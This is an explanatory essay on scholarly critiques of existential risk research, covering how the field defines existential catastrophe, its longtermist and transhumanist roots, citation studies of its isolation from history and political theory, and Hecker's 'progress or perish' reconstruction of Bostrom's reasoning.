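# Critiques of existential risk research: history, political theory and the concept of humanity

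## What is existential risk research, and what do its critics object to?

Existential risk research studies dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its future, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes, artificial intelligence and lasting world tyranny. The field took shape after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these dangers a common name in *Existential Risks* (2002), and it now brings together philosophers, physicists, computer scientists, economists and others. Their largely practical aim is to find the worst dangers and persuade governments, companies and other academics to reduce them.

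The critics, many of them from political theory, history and literary studies, object more to how existential risk researchers think about such dangers than to their concern with them. Much of that thinking goes back to an argument from 1984.

### Parfit's comparison

The argument appears in the closing pages of Derek Parfit's work of moral philosophy, *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, but he believed that the step from 99% to 100% is "very much greater" than the step from peace to 99%. He thought most people would disagree. They would plainly be right if only the people now living counted, since the first step kills 99 times as many people as the second.

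His reason has to do with time. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a remnant survives and rebuilds, nearly all of civilised history is still to come. If nobody survives, none of it is. Parfit compares the whole possible history to a day, of which everything so far takes up a fraction of a second. (For a civilisation five thousand years old, it works out at a little under half a second.)

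Parfit expected two very different groups to agree that the missing history matters so much. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total happiness, would point to the enormous amount of happiness that never comes about. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care instead about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. They would say that the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries, and that extinction would prevent them. So one can accept Parfit's comparison without being a utilitarian, although many of the people who later built on it were utilitarians.

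Accepting Parfit's comparison requires assuming that the survivors would rebuild. If the remaining 1% lived on at subsistence level and never rebuilt anything, most of what Parfit valued in the future would be lost, and the war that kills 99% would be much closer to extinction than to peace. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) quotes Parfit's passage at length and expects that civilisation would eventually recover even from a complete collapse. He argues that anyone who disagrees needs to explain why it would not. Still, the possibility of permanent collapse is one reason researchers in the field have wanted a wider concept than extinction.

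### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, so defining the first term requires defining the second. The narrowest definition counts only extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) word it as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They like this definition for its simplicity, and recommend using the plain term "extinction risk" wherever it is enough.

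Even the simple definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction needs refining. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so it is dying out early that could be a catastrophe. It also would not be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species, or if people left an uninhabitable Earth and lived equally well elsewhere. She therefore refines the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

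Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the loss of potential as well as extinction. In 2002 he sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is a personal and endurable risk, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and genocide is terminal for a whole people. Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" covers more than death, since a lifetime in prison also counts as terminal for a person. An existential disaster would therefore either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could recover from either, though Bostrom calls such events extremely horrible.

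The 2013 version, now the usual one in the field, keeps both halves but specifies that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for "desirable future development". Bostrom measures that potential largely by technological maturity, his term for a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. This makes the category wider than the word "existential" might suggest. If humanity lived on for as long as the Earth allows, somewhat richer than today, but never got much further, that would still count as "permanent stagnation", one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. The others are extinction, a technological maturity that is irremediably flawed, and a good one that is later ruined.

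Cotton-Barratt and Ord test these definitions on an invented case. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this is the wrong event to pick, because the worst of the damage had already been done and something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe is the takeover, because that is when humanity permanently lost its potential.

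Then they alter the case so that the regime takes over but humanity has a slight chance of one day escaping. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it is not, the concept leaves out the kind of event that people in the field want to prevent. If it is, and humanity does escape, then a "permanent" loss has turned out to be temporary. They conclude that the problem arises because potential comes in degrees.

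Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe most broadly, as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and the tyranny nothing, that freedom was secure before the takeover, and that the chance of escape afterwards is 5%. The takeover cuts the expected value of the future from 100 to 5, so it is an existential catastrophe whether or not people later escape. If the last chance of escape then disappears, the expected value falls from 5 to nothing, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people do escape, it rises from 5 back to 100. They call such an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden good turn in a fairy tale, and the chance of such an event "existential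 hope".

An example from Greaves shows why an existential catastrophe might be defined by the loss of expected value rather than by the value actually lost. Someone helps a stranger across the road, and the small delay affects which people are later born, which leads a century later to a permanent world tyranny. If any event that brings about an enormous loss is an existential catastrophe, then helping the stranger was one. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange, though not obviously mistaken. A definition in terms of expected value can avoid the oddity if it uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, because nobody at the time had any reason to think that helping the stranger would make the future worse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, so avoiding the oddity also requires choosing evidence-based probabilities, which their short paper does not do.

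Ord later returned to a definition closer to Bostrom's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He extends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we might give rise to, in a passage reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

All the definitions that go beyond extinction contain an evaluative term and leave it open. Bostrom's definition does not specify which developments would be desirable, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" stands for whatever we care about and want in the world. This is a reasonable way to write a definition that people with different moral views can share, but somebody has to specify what is desirable or valuable before anyone can use the concept to decide what to do.

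### Transhumanism and longtermism

Two bodies of thought have contributed most to the field's understanding of humanity's potential. One is transhumanism, the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Three of the four categories into which Bostrom sorted existential risks in 2002 refer to "posthumanity", the condition that overcoming those limits would lead to. A "crunch", for example, is a future in which human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity. By 2013 his classification referred to technological maturity instead, but Bostrom still held that permanently preventing any transformative change in human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

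Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the chief one. The reasoning resembles Parfit's but adds figures, some of the best known of which come from Bostrom. His cautious estimate is that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (one in a hundred million) then has an expected value of a hundred million lives. If he includes space settlement and minds that run on computers, the number of possible lives rises to 10⁵².

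The sums assume that a life usually has positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. Bostrom states these assumptions explicitly and describes them as a simplification. Not everyone accepts them, and Greaves notes that it is controversial whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. Some philosophers give preventing suffering a strong priority over creating happiness, and some think the world would be better off without humans because they do so much harm to other species.

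A person can hold either transhumanist or longtermist views without the other. Someone could care a great deal about people a million years from now and hope that they will be just like us, or could want a longer life and a better memory without any view about the far future. Historically, though, the two have tended to appear together in the field. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) distinguish three waves of research, which they say overlap, with many scholars moving between them. Transhumanism shaped the work of the early 2000s. The second wave, after 2009, was longtermist and closely tied to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with the time and money they have. More recent work borrows from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and focuses less on ethics. An objection to transhumanism may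 therefore apply fully to Bostrom's papers but not to much of what other people in the field now do.

### The institutions

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits it with introducing the concept of existential risk, though Bostrom's first paper on the subject is older than the institute. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds". In a reply that appears in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason for it.

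A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good. Its staff included philosophers, economists and psychologists, and it produced much of the academic literature on longtermism. It closed at the end of July 2025.

The field has always extended beyond Oxford. In his 2018 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, the political theorist Kim Hecker listed fourteen organisations, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also noted financial and other support from technology entrepreneurs such as Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. By the time it closed, the Future of Humanity Institute could claim that AI companies, government agencies and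 charities had taken up questions that once had a precarious place in a single philosophy department.

### The objections in outline

Hecker's thesis was the first systematic attempt to examine existential risk research from the perspective of political thought. He objects that the field draws on many other disciplines but makes almost no use of history and political theory, so its researchers think they are more alone in their concerns than they are.

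Hecker also makes the related objection that researchers start from the states in which humanity might end up, judge them by what technology could make possible, and so turn the future into a "technological optimisation problem". Hecker further argues that this work tends not to examine its assumptions about human beings and their agency, so the humanity everyone wants to save remains unclear.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call the mix of utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions in the field's most widely read works the "techno-utopian approach". They object that researchers who follow it pay too little attention to the social and political conditions that produce catastrophes and determine how much harm they do.

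## Does the field neglect history and political theory?

According to Hecker, neither history nor political theory had a prominent role in existential risk research in 2018, although people from law, astrophysics, synthetic biology and many other disciplines had joined it. His list of contributors does include a political scientist, Allan Dafoe of Yale, who directed a programme on the governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. But political theory is narrower than political science. Political theorists ask, for instance, what makes authority legitimate and what freedom consists in, and one can study how governments prepare for pandemics without asking either question.

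Hecker quotes two researchers in the field to show that those who work in it think they are almost alone. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, wrote in 2017 that "only a small community of serious thinkers" had so far seriously addressed existential risks. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that "three serious books and one major paper" on the topic had appeared in recent years.

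Bostrom repeated the complaint in 2013 with a chart showing that a search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned far fewer papers for "human extinction" than for "dung beetles". He suggested several causes, including the number of disciplines involved, unsolved problems in population ethics, and the difficulty of thinking clearly about the end of humanity. None of these explanations allows for the possibility that his search missed scholars who had studied the same danger under other names, for example in papers on nuclear war that never use the phrase "human extinction".

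Hecker reads these claims charitably, as meaning that almost nobody had studied the end of humanity in general. Bostrom knew about Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, so he cannot have meant that nobody had worried about it before. Earlier authors started from a particular danger, such as pesticides or the hydrogen bomb, and mentioned extinction as the worst case, whereas Bostrom and his successors start from extinction and work back to anything that might cause it. Hecker accepts that this approach is new, but not the underlying questions. Philosophers have asked for centuries what modern technology does to human agency and human value, and he thinks that researchers who believe they are the only ones studying these questions show "a lack of knowledge" about their own field.

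Even the part that Hecker accepts needs some qualification. In 1979 the science fiction writer and biochemist Isaac Asimov published *A Choice of Catastrophes*, which Beard and Torres call the first book-length non-fiction treatment of possible existential catastrophes. The book does not contradict Bostrom, who was writing about "recent years", but surveys of the ways the world might end were already established by 2002. Bostrom added a definition, an ethical argument for putting these dangers above all others, and a research programme.

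Political theorists also neglected existential risk research. When Hecker looked for discussions of the field in political science, he found two scholars of international relations who touched on it in passing.

### The evidence and the excuse

Hecker surveyed the field's books, articles, working papers, blog posts, policy reports and web pages, looking for shared assumptions. Between October 2014 and October 2018 he also went to talks, workshops and conferences in Cambridge, Oxford and the House of Commons. He was therefore well informed about the field, but he did not count who cites whom, and he concentrated on Bostrom and other authors at Oxford because he took their work to be central. Since he read mainly what a philosophy institute published, he was likely to find a lot of philosophy, so his finding is best taken as a judgement about the most influential texts.

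He also grants that the field has an excuse, since its mission is practical and history and political theory are largely reflective disciplines that do not easily serve practical ends. Someone deciding how to regulate the synthesis of dangerous viruses, for example, may reasonably consult a virologist before a historian of ideas.

The excuse is weaker than Hecker allows, because many of the field's practical proposals are political. One researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute recommended a special intelligence service to watch for the misuse of certain technologies. A joint report by that institute, the Global Priorities Project and the Finnish foreign ministry included proposals to represent future generations politically and to make "existential risk negligence" a crime against humanity. Carrying out these proposals would require deciding who may speak for people who do not exist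 yet and who supervises the intelligence service. Political theory regularly deals with practical questions like these.

### Absence and incompatibility

Hecker makes two separate claims. The first is that history and political theory are absent from the field, or nearly so. Anyone can check this by looking at what researchers read and write, and appointing a few good historians and political theorists might fix it. The second is that the field's way of thinking has no room for what these disciplines offer. Hecker writes that the field wants to save humanity "based on a logic that cannot make sense of this concept to begin with". If he is right about that, such appointments would not help much.

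Evidence for the first claim does not necessarily support the second. A field can lack historians because of who founded and funded it, yet still be able to learn from them. It can also employ dozens of historians but use them only to supply examples.

Taken literally, the second claim is also hard to reconcile with Hecker's own project. He speaks of "infusing" existential risk research with history and political theory, and expects both sides to gain from it. This would have little point if the framework could absorb nothing from outside. A more plausible version is that researchers can use history as a source of cases without changing how they think, but would have to revise their basic concepts to take in an inquiry into what "humanity" or "technology" means. That version can be tested, at least roughly, by looking at what the field has done with the historical work it has acquired since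 2018.

### What the citation data show

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic bibliometric review of the field, meaning a quantitative study of its publications and their references. "Global catastrophic risk" is the broader of the field's two main terms, since it also covers disasters that kill a large share of humanity without ending it. The reviewers are mostly insiders, though one, Luke Kemp, co-wrote *Democratising Risk*.

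In July 2024 the reviewers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing either "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They then compared the documents' reference lists, because papers that cite the same works are probably part of the same discussion. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents also cited it, so that two papers didn't seem closely related just because both cited a famous one. Software sorted the documents into clusters, and the reviewers discarded clusters on unrelated subjects, such as papers that use "existential risk" to mean a threat to an individual patient, which left 1,105 documents.

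These documents fall into ten clusters. One, which the reviewers call "foundations", contains the field's key conceptual texts. Three cover the dangers of pandemics, artificial intelligence and climate change. The other six cover new biotechnologies, food supply resilience, transhumanism, governance, risk management, and how people reason about risk.

There is no cluster for history or political theory. The governance cluster comes closest to political theory, but its largest theme is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space. Much of the rest concerns definitions, models of global governance and the role of innovation. The cluster's share of the literature has shrunk since the 2000s.

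The field does use history, though the work is scattered across the clusters. Jehn and colleagues find that authors often use it to put a topic in a broader context or to draw lessons from past events, especially in the pandemics and foundations clusters. One paper traces the use of protective masks to the Manchurian plague of 1910–11. Another, outside the main clusters, surveys past famines, wars and epidemics, and concludes that societies mostly responded on a small scale, treating the symptoms in the interest of their elites. That conclusion is relevant to any expectation that governments will act on behalf of humanity.

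The field's links to other disciplines are uneven. The foundations cluster shares most of its references with the clusters on climate change and artificial intelligence. Climate research is the best connected overall, and the reviewers think it links ideas about global catastrophe to more general work on risk. Elsewhere, authors often mention existential risk as a point for discussion and then return to their own subject. Most research on nuclear war has no bibliographic connection to the field. The reviewers found no document explicitly about conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, although political scientists have written about such conflict for decades. The reviewers also suggest using more quantitative history, such as the Seshat database of past societies. They conclude that the field is "still partially isolated from other research communities".

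That is close to what Hecker said seven years earlier, but the reviewers explain it differently. People had studied nuclear war as a separate subject since 1945, long before anyone spoke of existential risk, and they kept publishing in their own journals. The reviewers suspect that something similar explains the field's thin coverage of ecosystem collapse. Nobody thinks that ecology or the modelling of nuclear winter is conceptually at odds with existential risk research. So a discipline can be missing from the citation data for mundane reasons, and the absence of political theory does not show that it would not fit.

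The review gives a mixed picture of the field's diversity. The number of documents rose from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and their subjects spread from a narrow set of philosophical discussions to topics such as emergency food supplies. Still, about a quarter of each year's publications concern artificial intelligence. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the literature. About three quarters of the authors are men, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. These figures don't directly measure the range of disciplines, and the concentration of authorship is more relevant here. A small group wrote most of the documents in the foundations cluster, which contains the field's definitions, and starting assumptions survive more easily when few people are in a position to revise them.

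### What the counts cannot show

Jehn and colleagues searched for two phrases, so their sample includes only work that uses them, and they say the relevant literature is much larger. This seriously limits what the sample can show about Hecker's charge, because the older works he thinks the field has neglected were written before the phrases had their present meaning. Much of the field's own discussion also takes place on websites such as the Effective Altruism Forum, which OpenAlex does not cover.

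The totals also depend heavily on the database. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, found 455 documents for "existential risk" in Scopus and 244 in Web of Science, another index of academic literature. Bostrom's comparison with research on dung beetles deserves the same caution.

Roughly half of the documents that Jehn and colleagues found had too little in common with the rest to join any cluster. The reviewers went through these by hand and found several critiques of the field, including *Democratising Risk*. OpenAlex sometimes has incomplete reference lists, which seems a likelier explanation for that paper's exclusion than a difference in what critics and researchers read. *Democratising Risk* is about the field's best-known works, and the unclustered documents also include *The Era of Global Risk*, an introduction to the field by people who work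 in it.

The main problem with comparing reference lists is that it doesn't show how a paper uses its sources. A paper may cite a historian in its first sentence and then make the same argument it would have made without the citation. Testing Hecker's charge properly would require counting how often papers in the field cite historians and political theorists, then reading those papers to see whether the cited work affected their arguments.

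### The field writes its own history

Beard and Torres's history of the field, which runs to 2020, is the clearest case of researchers taking up part of the work that Hecker wanted. Hecker had named Torres as one of the field's most influential authors. Beard and Torres distinguish three waves of research by their definitions, values, classifications and methods. They treat each wave as what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, meaning a set of concepts and practices.

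They describe a long prehistory before the three waves, which suggests that the community of serious thinkers was larger than Rees implies. It includes Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague helps to kill everyone but the narrator, and essays on extinction by H. G. Wells. After 1945 the history is largely about worried scientists. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded an association called International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide.

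Beard and Torres use this history to criticise the field's method. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter reasoned along a simple chain, from war to firestorms to soot in the stratosphere to famine. According to Beard and Torres, Bostrom and his colleagues largely adopted this approach, looking for the trigger of each disaster in order to remove it. This approach works only if a small number of fairly simple causal paths lead to catastrophe. Beard and Torres also show that the field's utilitarian and transhumanist values came from particular people at a particular time. Hecker had asked for this kind of account, in which the field's outlook appears as one historical possibility among others.

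There are still gaps. The forerunners in their prehistory are mostly novelists and natural scientists, and do not include Hannah Arendt or Günther Anders, the postwar political thinkers whom Hecker considers most relevant.

Other historical and political work has appeared since Hecker wrote. Thomas Moynihan has traced the idea of human extinction from the eighteenth century onwards, Kemp has studied the collapse of past societies, and the political scientist Nathan Sears examined how great powers respond to threats to all of humanity. The phrase "no prominent role" is now too strong for history, but it is still fair for political theory, which has entered the field mainly through its critics.

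### Have the concepts changed?

The 2025 review by Sundaram and Mani, two researchers at the Cambridge centre, gives a fair idea of how much of this has reached the field's basic concepts. They wrote it for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. It opens with a short history based on Beard and Torres, but mistakenly places Bostrom's early work and its transhumanism in the second wave, where Beard and Torres place them in the first. Nothing later in the review depends on this minor error, which suggests that the history is there as background.

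Two other passages are more revealing. When Sundaram and Mani explain why the literature is hard to count, they set aside theological and apocalyptic writing as "quite separate" from their concerns. This is sensible for their purpose, but historians disagree about whether the two are separate. Later they use history to supply measurements for a category that was already defined, checking past disasters against a common threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of the world's population. The Black Death meets the threshold, but the influenza of 1918 does not, since even the highest estimate of 100 million deaths is 5.4% of the population at the time.

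Definitions of existential risk have shifted somewhat. Sundaram and Mani point out that most of them describe an end state, such as a number of deaths or a loss of future prospects, and leave out how the world might get there. For their own review, they define existential risk by the extinction of humanity or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, with no mention of humanity's potential. Unlike Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this one would not count a comfortable world that never developed much further as an existential catastrophe. But it still names two end states, and they adopted it to suit a review for disaster agencies, without arguing from history or political theory.

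Researchers have changed how they analyse existential risk more than how they define it. Sundaram and Mani describe a scheme for identifying which critical system a disaster would disrupt, how the damage would spread around the world, and why attempts at prevention would fail. Other recent work treats vulnerability as part of the risk. These ideas draw mostly on disaster studies and research on complex systems, which shows that the field can learn from other disciplines.

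Jehn and colleagues' paper is a good example of how far the historical work has influenced the field. They cite Moynihan near the start, to explain that people first had to realise humanity could die out, and then give the usual definitions. Later they call the definition in terms of lost potential "ambiguous and ideologically idiosyncratic", which is almost what a critic would say. They also recommend that the field call itself "global catastrophic risk" instead, but mainly because that term is easier to search for.

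Researchers have mostly added the newer historical work alongside the field's core concepts, without using it to revise them. This could be because the more modest version of Hecker's conceptual claim is true, and researchers can use history only as background and as a source of cases. It could also be because the people who write the field's definitions wanted something a government agency could use and had no pressing reason to ask a political theorist. The publication record does not show which explanation is right.

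## How does reasoning from humanity's possible endings turn the future into a technical problem?

In the first chapter of his thesis, Hecker argues that the field's concepts leave little room for political theory. He bases this on premises taken from existential risk researchers, not on citation counts. He concludes that anyone who reasons backwards from the ways humanity might end will decide that humanity has to perfect its technology. The remaining questions are then mostly technical ones about what to develop, in what order and how safely.

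Hecker notices that Bostrom often writes in the future perfect. Bostrom imagines a point in the very distant future and asks what will have to have happened if people are still around. Seen from there, human history has two possible outcomes. If humanity still exists, it must have developed technology far beyond anything now conceivable, because otherwise some disaster would have killed everyone. If humanity is gone, either technology caused the disaster or it was not advanced enough to prevent it. How people lived and governed themselves in the meantime matters only because it made one outcome or the other more likely.

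### The five premises

Hecker attributes five premises to the field:

1. Natural events, such as a massive meteorite strike, a supervolcano or the death of the Sun, will one day threaten to wipe humanity out.
2. None of them has to succeed. People could prevent the event, shelter from it or move to other planets, and so survive indefinitely.
3. For the foreseeable future, technology is the greatest source of existential risk.
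4. Unless research effectively stops, humanity will develop every important technological capability that is possible.
5. People can manage the order in which discoveries arrive, and some orders are safer than others.

Nobody in the field sets out the premises in this sequence, but each is easy to find there. Bostrom states the premise that humanity will develop every important capability almost word for word. Hecker infers the premise about the order of discoveries from Bostrom's advice on which technologies to hold back. "Indefinitely" has to be read a little loosely, since Greaves is surely right that the heat death of the universe will kill anyone still alive.

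The usual argument for the premise about technology is that humans have already survived many volcanoes and meteorites, but have only just begun to live with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Hecker adds that Rees has put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 50%, Bostrom at 30% and Elon Musk at 20%. If nature accounts for very little of that risk, technology and other human activity must account for nearly all of it.

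Such figures are less certain than they look. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) recalls once suggesting that it would be misguided to put the risk below 25%, with no time limit. In a shorter essay with the same title, he applies the same figure to the twenty-first century. He also admits that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. But Hecker's reconstruction doesn't depend on a risk near 25%. It requires only that technology be more dangerous than nature, which few people in the field would dispute.

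### From survival to technology

An asteroid that killed everyone in the Stone Age would have been bad luck. If one killed everyone in 2500, after people had centuries to build something that could deflect it, the extinction would be, on the field's premises, a failure to prepare or to develop the means of preparing. Hecker concludes that every natural risk turns into a human one, and that the distinction between the two becomes obsolete.

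Next he equates failing to prepare with failing to develop technology. Deflecting asteroids and settling other planets require capabilities that nobody has yet. If research stopped for good, humanity would last only until the first natural disaster it could not handle. Hecker sums this up as "progress or perish", though Bostrom avoids the word "progress" because more technology need not make anything better. On this view, a world government that banned research would be an existential catastrophe from the day it took power, even if the asteroid were thousands of years away.

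Yet technology is also what is most likely to kill everyone in the meantime, and many technologies reduce one risk while raising another. Hecker cites Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who point out that nuclear power reduces the risk from climate change but may increase the risk from nuclear weapons. Humanity cannot stop developing technology, and rushing would be dangerous, so the remaining task is to develop it as safely as possible. Hecker calls the role this leaves for politics and ethics "purely instrumental, auxiliary". Whether a government polices its laboratories matters because it affects the odds of survival, and whether its authority is legitimate matters only if that affects them too.

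These conclusions are Hecker's own inferences, and the early ones are hasty. Researchers who accept that people could have deflected an asteroid still have good reason to call it a natural risk. Humanity's long survival is evidence about the risk from asteroids, which have been around the whole time, but almost no evidence about the risk from engineered viruses. The distinction between natural and human-made risks may no longer determine who is responsible, but researchers still need it to estimate probabilities.

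Preparation also doesn't always require new technology. When an earthquake flattens badly built houses, engineers may already have known how to build better ones, and the failure lies with whoever did not enforce the building code. Much of what existential risk researchers recommend, including food stores, quarantine and rules for laboratories, doesn't require new technology either.

Bostrom could reply that *The Future of Humanity* uses "technology" very broadly, for all the useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes language, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American handbook on running meetings, and it would certainly include a building code. But under this definition, the claim that humanity needs technology to survive is nearly a truism, and a parliament is a kind of tool. That is very close to the view of politics that Hecker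 objects to, so the reply helps Hecker's case more than Bostrom's.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's premise, which he calls the technological completion conjecture, is that humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. A capability is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean in a few hours, and several technologies may provide it. So the conjecture could hold even if nobody invented the jet engine, provided that people found another way to cross oceans quickly.

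In a footnote, Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box that represents the space of possible capabilities. Where you pour the sand decides where piles build up first, but if you keep pouring, it eventually fills the whole box. In the same way, even a capability that nobody is funding will eventually arrive, either by an indirect route or because general advances have made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

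Hecker draws two consequences from the conjecture. The first is that humanity can only complete technology or stop it altogether, so it cannot continue research while permanently refusing one particular capability. The second is that the range of capabilities humanity ends up with does not depend on culture, economics or politics. Hecker compares these capabilities to Plato's realm of ideas, because inventors seem only to uncover what was already there.

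Hecker is right about what the conjecture excludes. But Bostrom also lists two ways it could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop some technology they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere. The second possibility is the selective refusal that Hecker has in mind. Hecker quotes the sentence to show that Bostrom leaves no middle ground, but Bostrom wrote it to explain what would refute the conjecture.

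Bostrom also gives a weaker version, in which humanity obtains "most" of the important capabilities, and allows that someone might find the idea plausible without thinking it strictly true. The EA Forum's glossary entry *Technological completion conjecture* omits these qualifications and extends the hypothesis to all the capabilities that the laws of physics allow, whether important or not. Hecker's reading fits the entry's version better than it fits Bostrom's paper.

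The comparison with Plato seems unfair. One can believe that there are limits to what any engine can do, whatever culture builds it, without believing in a realm of ideas. The doubtful part of the conjecture is its social claim that somebody will eventually look everywhere, since people, unlike sand in a box, sometimes have reason to stay out of a corner.

Even if the conjecture is true, it leaves more for politics to decide than Hecker suggests. Bostrom says explicitly that people who obtain a capability need not use it. Airlines, for example, gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003, although they still knew how to operate them. He writes that what happens when humanity has all the important capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, the legal and cultural setting, individual choices and chance.

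### Is the end of technological development a catastrophe?

Humanity reaches technological maturity when its productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Hecker cites Torres's formula that a risk is existential if and only if it prevents humanity from reaching this safe state. He infers that "end of technological development" and "existential catastrophe" appear to be synonymous in the field.

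Bostrom distinguishes existential catastrophe from the end of technological development. He hopes humanity will reach technological maturity, where development ends because nothing important is left to develop. He would also count a permanent world tyranny as a catastrophe, even if its technology were flawless and it never interfered with research.

It is true, more narrowly, that Bostrom counts any *permanent* halt that leaves humanity well short of maturity as an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. Hecker's reconstruction of his reasoning relies on asteroids and volcanoes, but Bostrom would count even a comfortable world with perfect defences against nature as stagnant, because humanity would have fallen short of what it could have become.

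This makes Hecker's objection harder to answer in one way, since a better asteroid defence would not make it acceptable to stop. But it also limits the objection to people who measure humanity's potential by its technology, as Bostrom largely does, so it does not apply to Sundaram and Mani, whose definition doesn't mention potential.

This reasoning also assumes that technological maturity would be safe. Bostrom gives some reasons one might believe that the risk will fall after the next few centuries, though he doesn't claim to have shown them. By then humanity may have spread to several planets, superintelligent machines may be doing its planning, and the most dangerous inventions may already be behind it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explicitly assumes that maturity is desirable and stable, though the path to it may be dangerous. If instead mature technology would let any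 small group destroy everyone else, no order of discovery would lead to safety. Humanity would then have a reason to stop before reaching maturity, and "progress or perish" would be bad advice.

### How long could humanity stop?

The force of "progress or perish" depends on how dangerous nature is. In The Precipice, Ord puts the chance of a natural existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000, and the total risk from all causes at one in six. He explains part of his reasoning in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). *Homo sapiens* has survived for some 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1% in each, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion.

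*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that he intends his estimates to show "the right order of magnitude". Humanity's survival so far does not by itself rule out a somewhat higher figure. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity would still have had about a 14% chance of surviving until now, which is low but plausible. Both numbers are therefore worth using.

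If humanity pauses technological development for *n* centuries and the risk of a natural catastrophe is *p* in each century, the chance that one strikes during the pause is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Length of pause | Risk at 1 in 10,000 per century | Risk at 1 in 1,000 per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 years | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 years | 63% | over 99.9% |

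On Ord's figure, a pause of two centuries would add 0.02 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a pause of a thousand years would add about 0.1. Over a million years, catastrophe becomes more likely than not.

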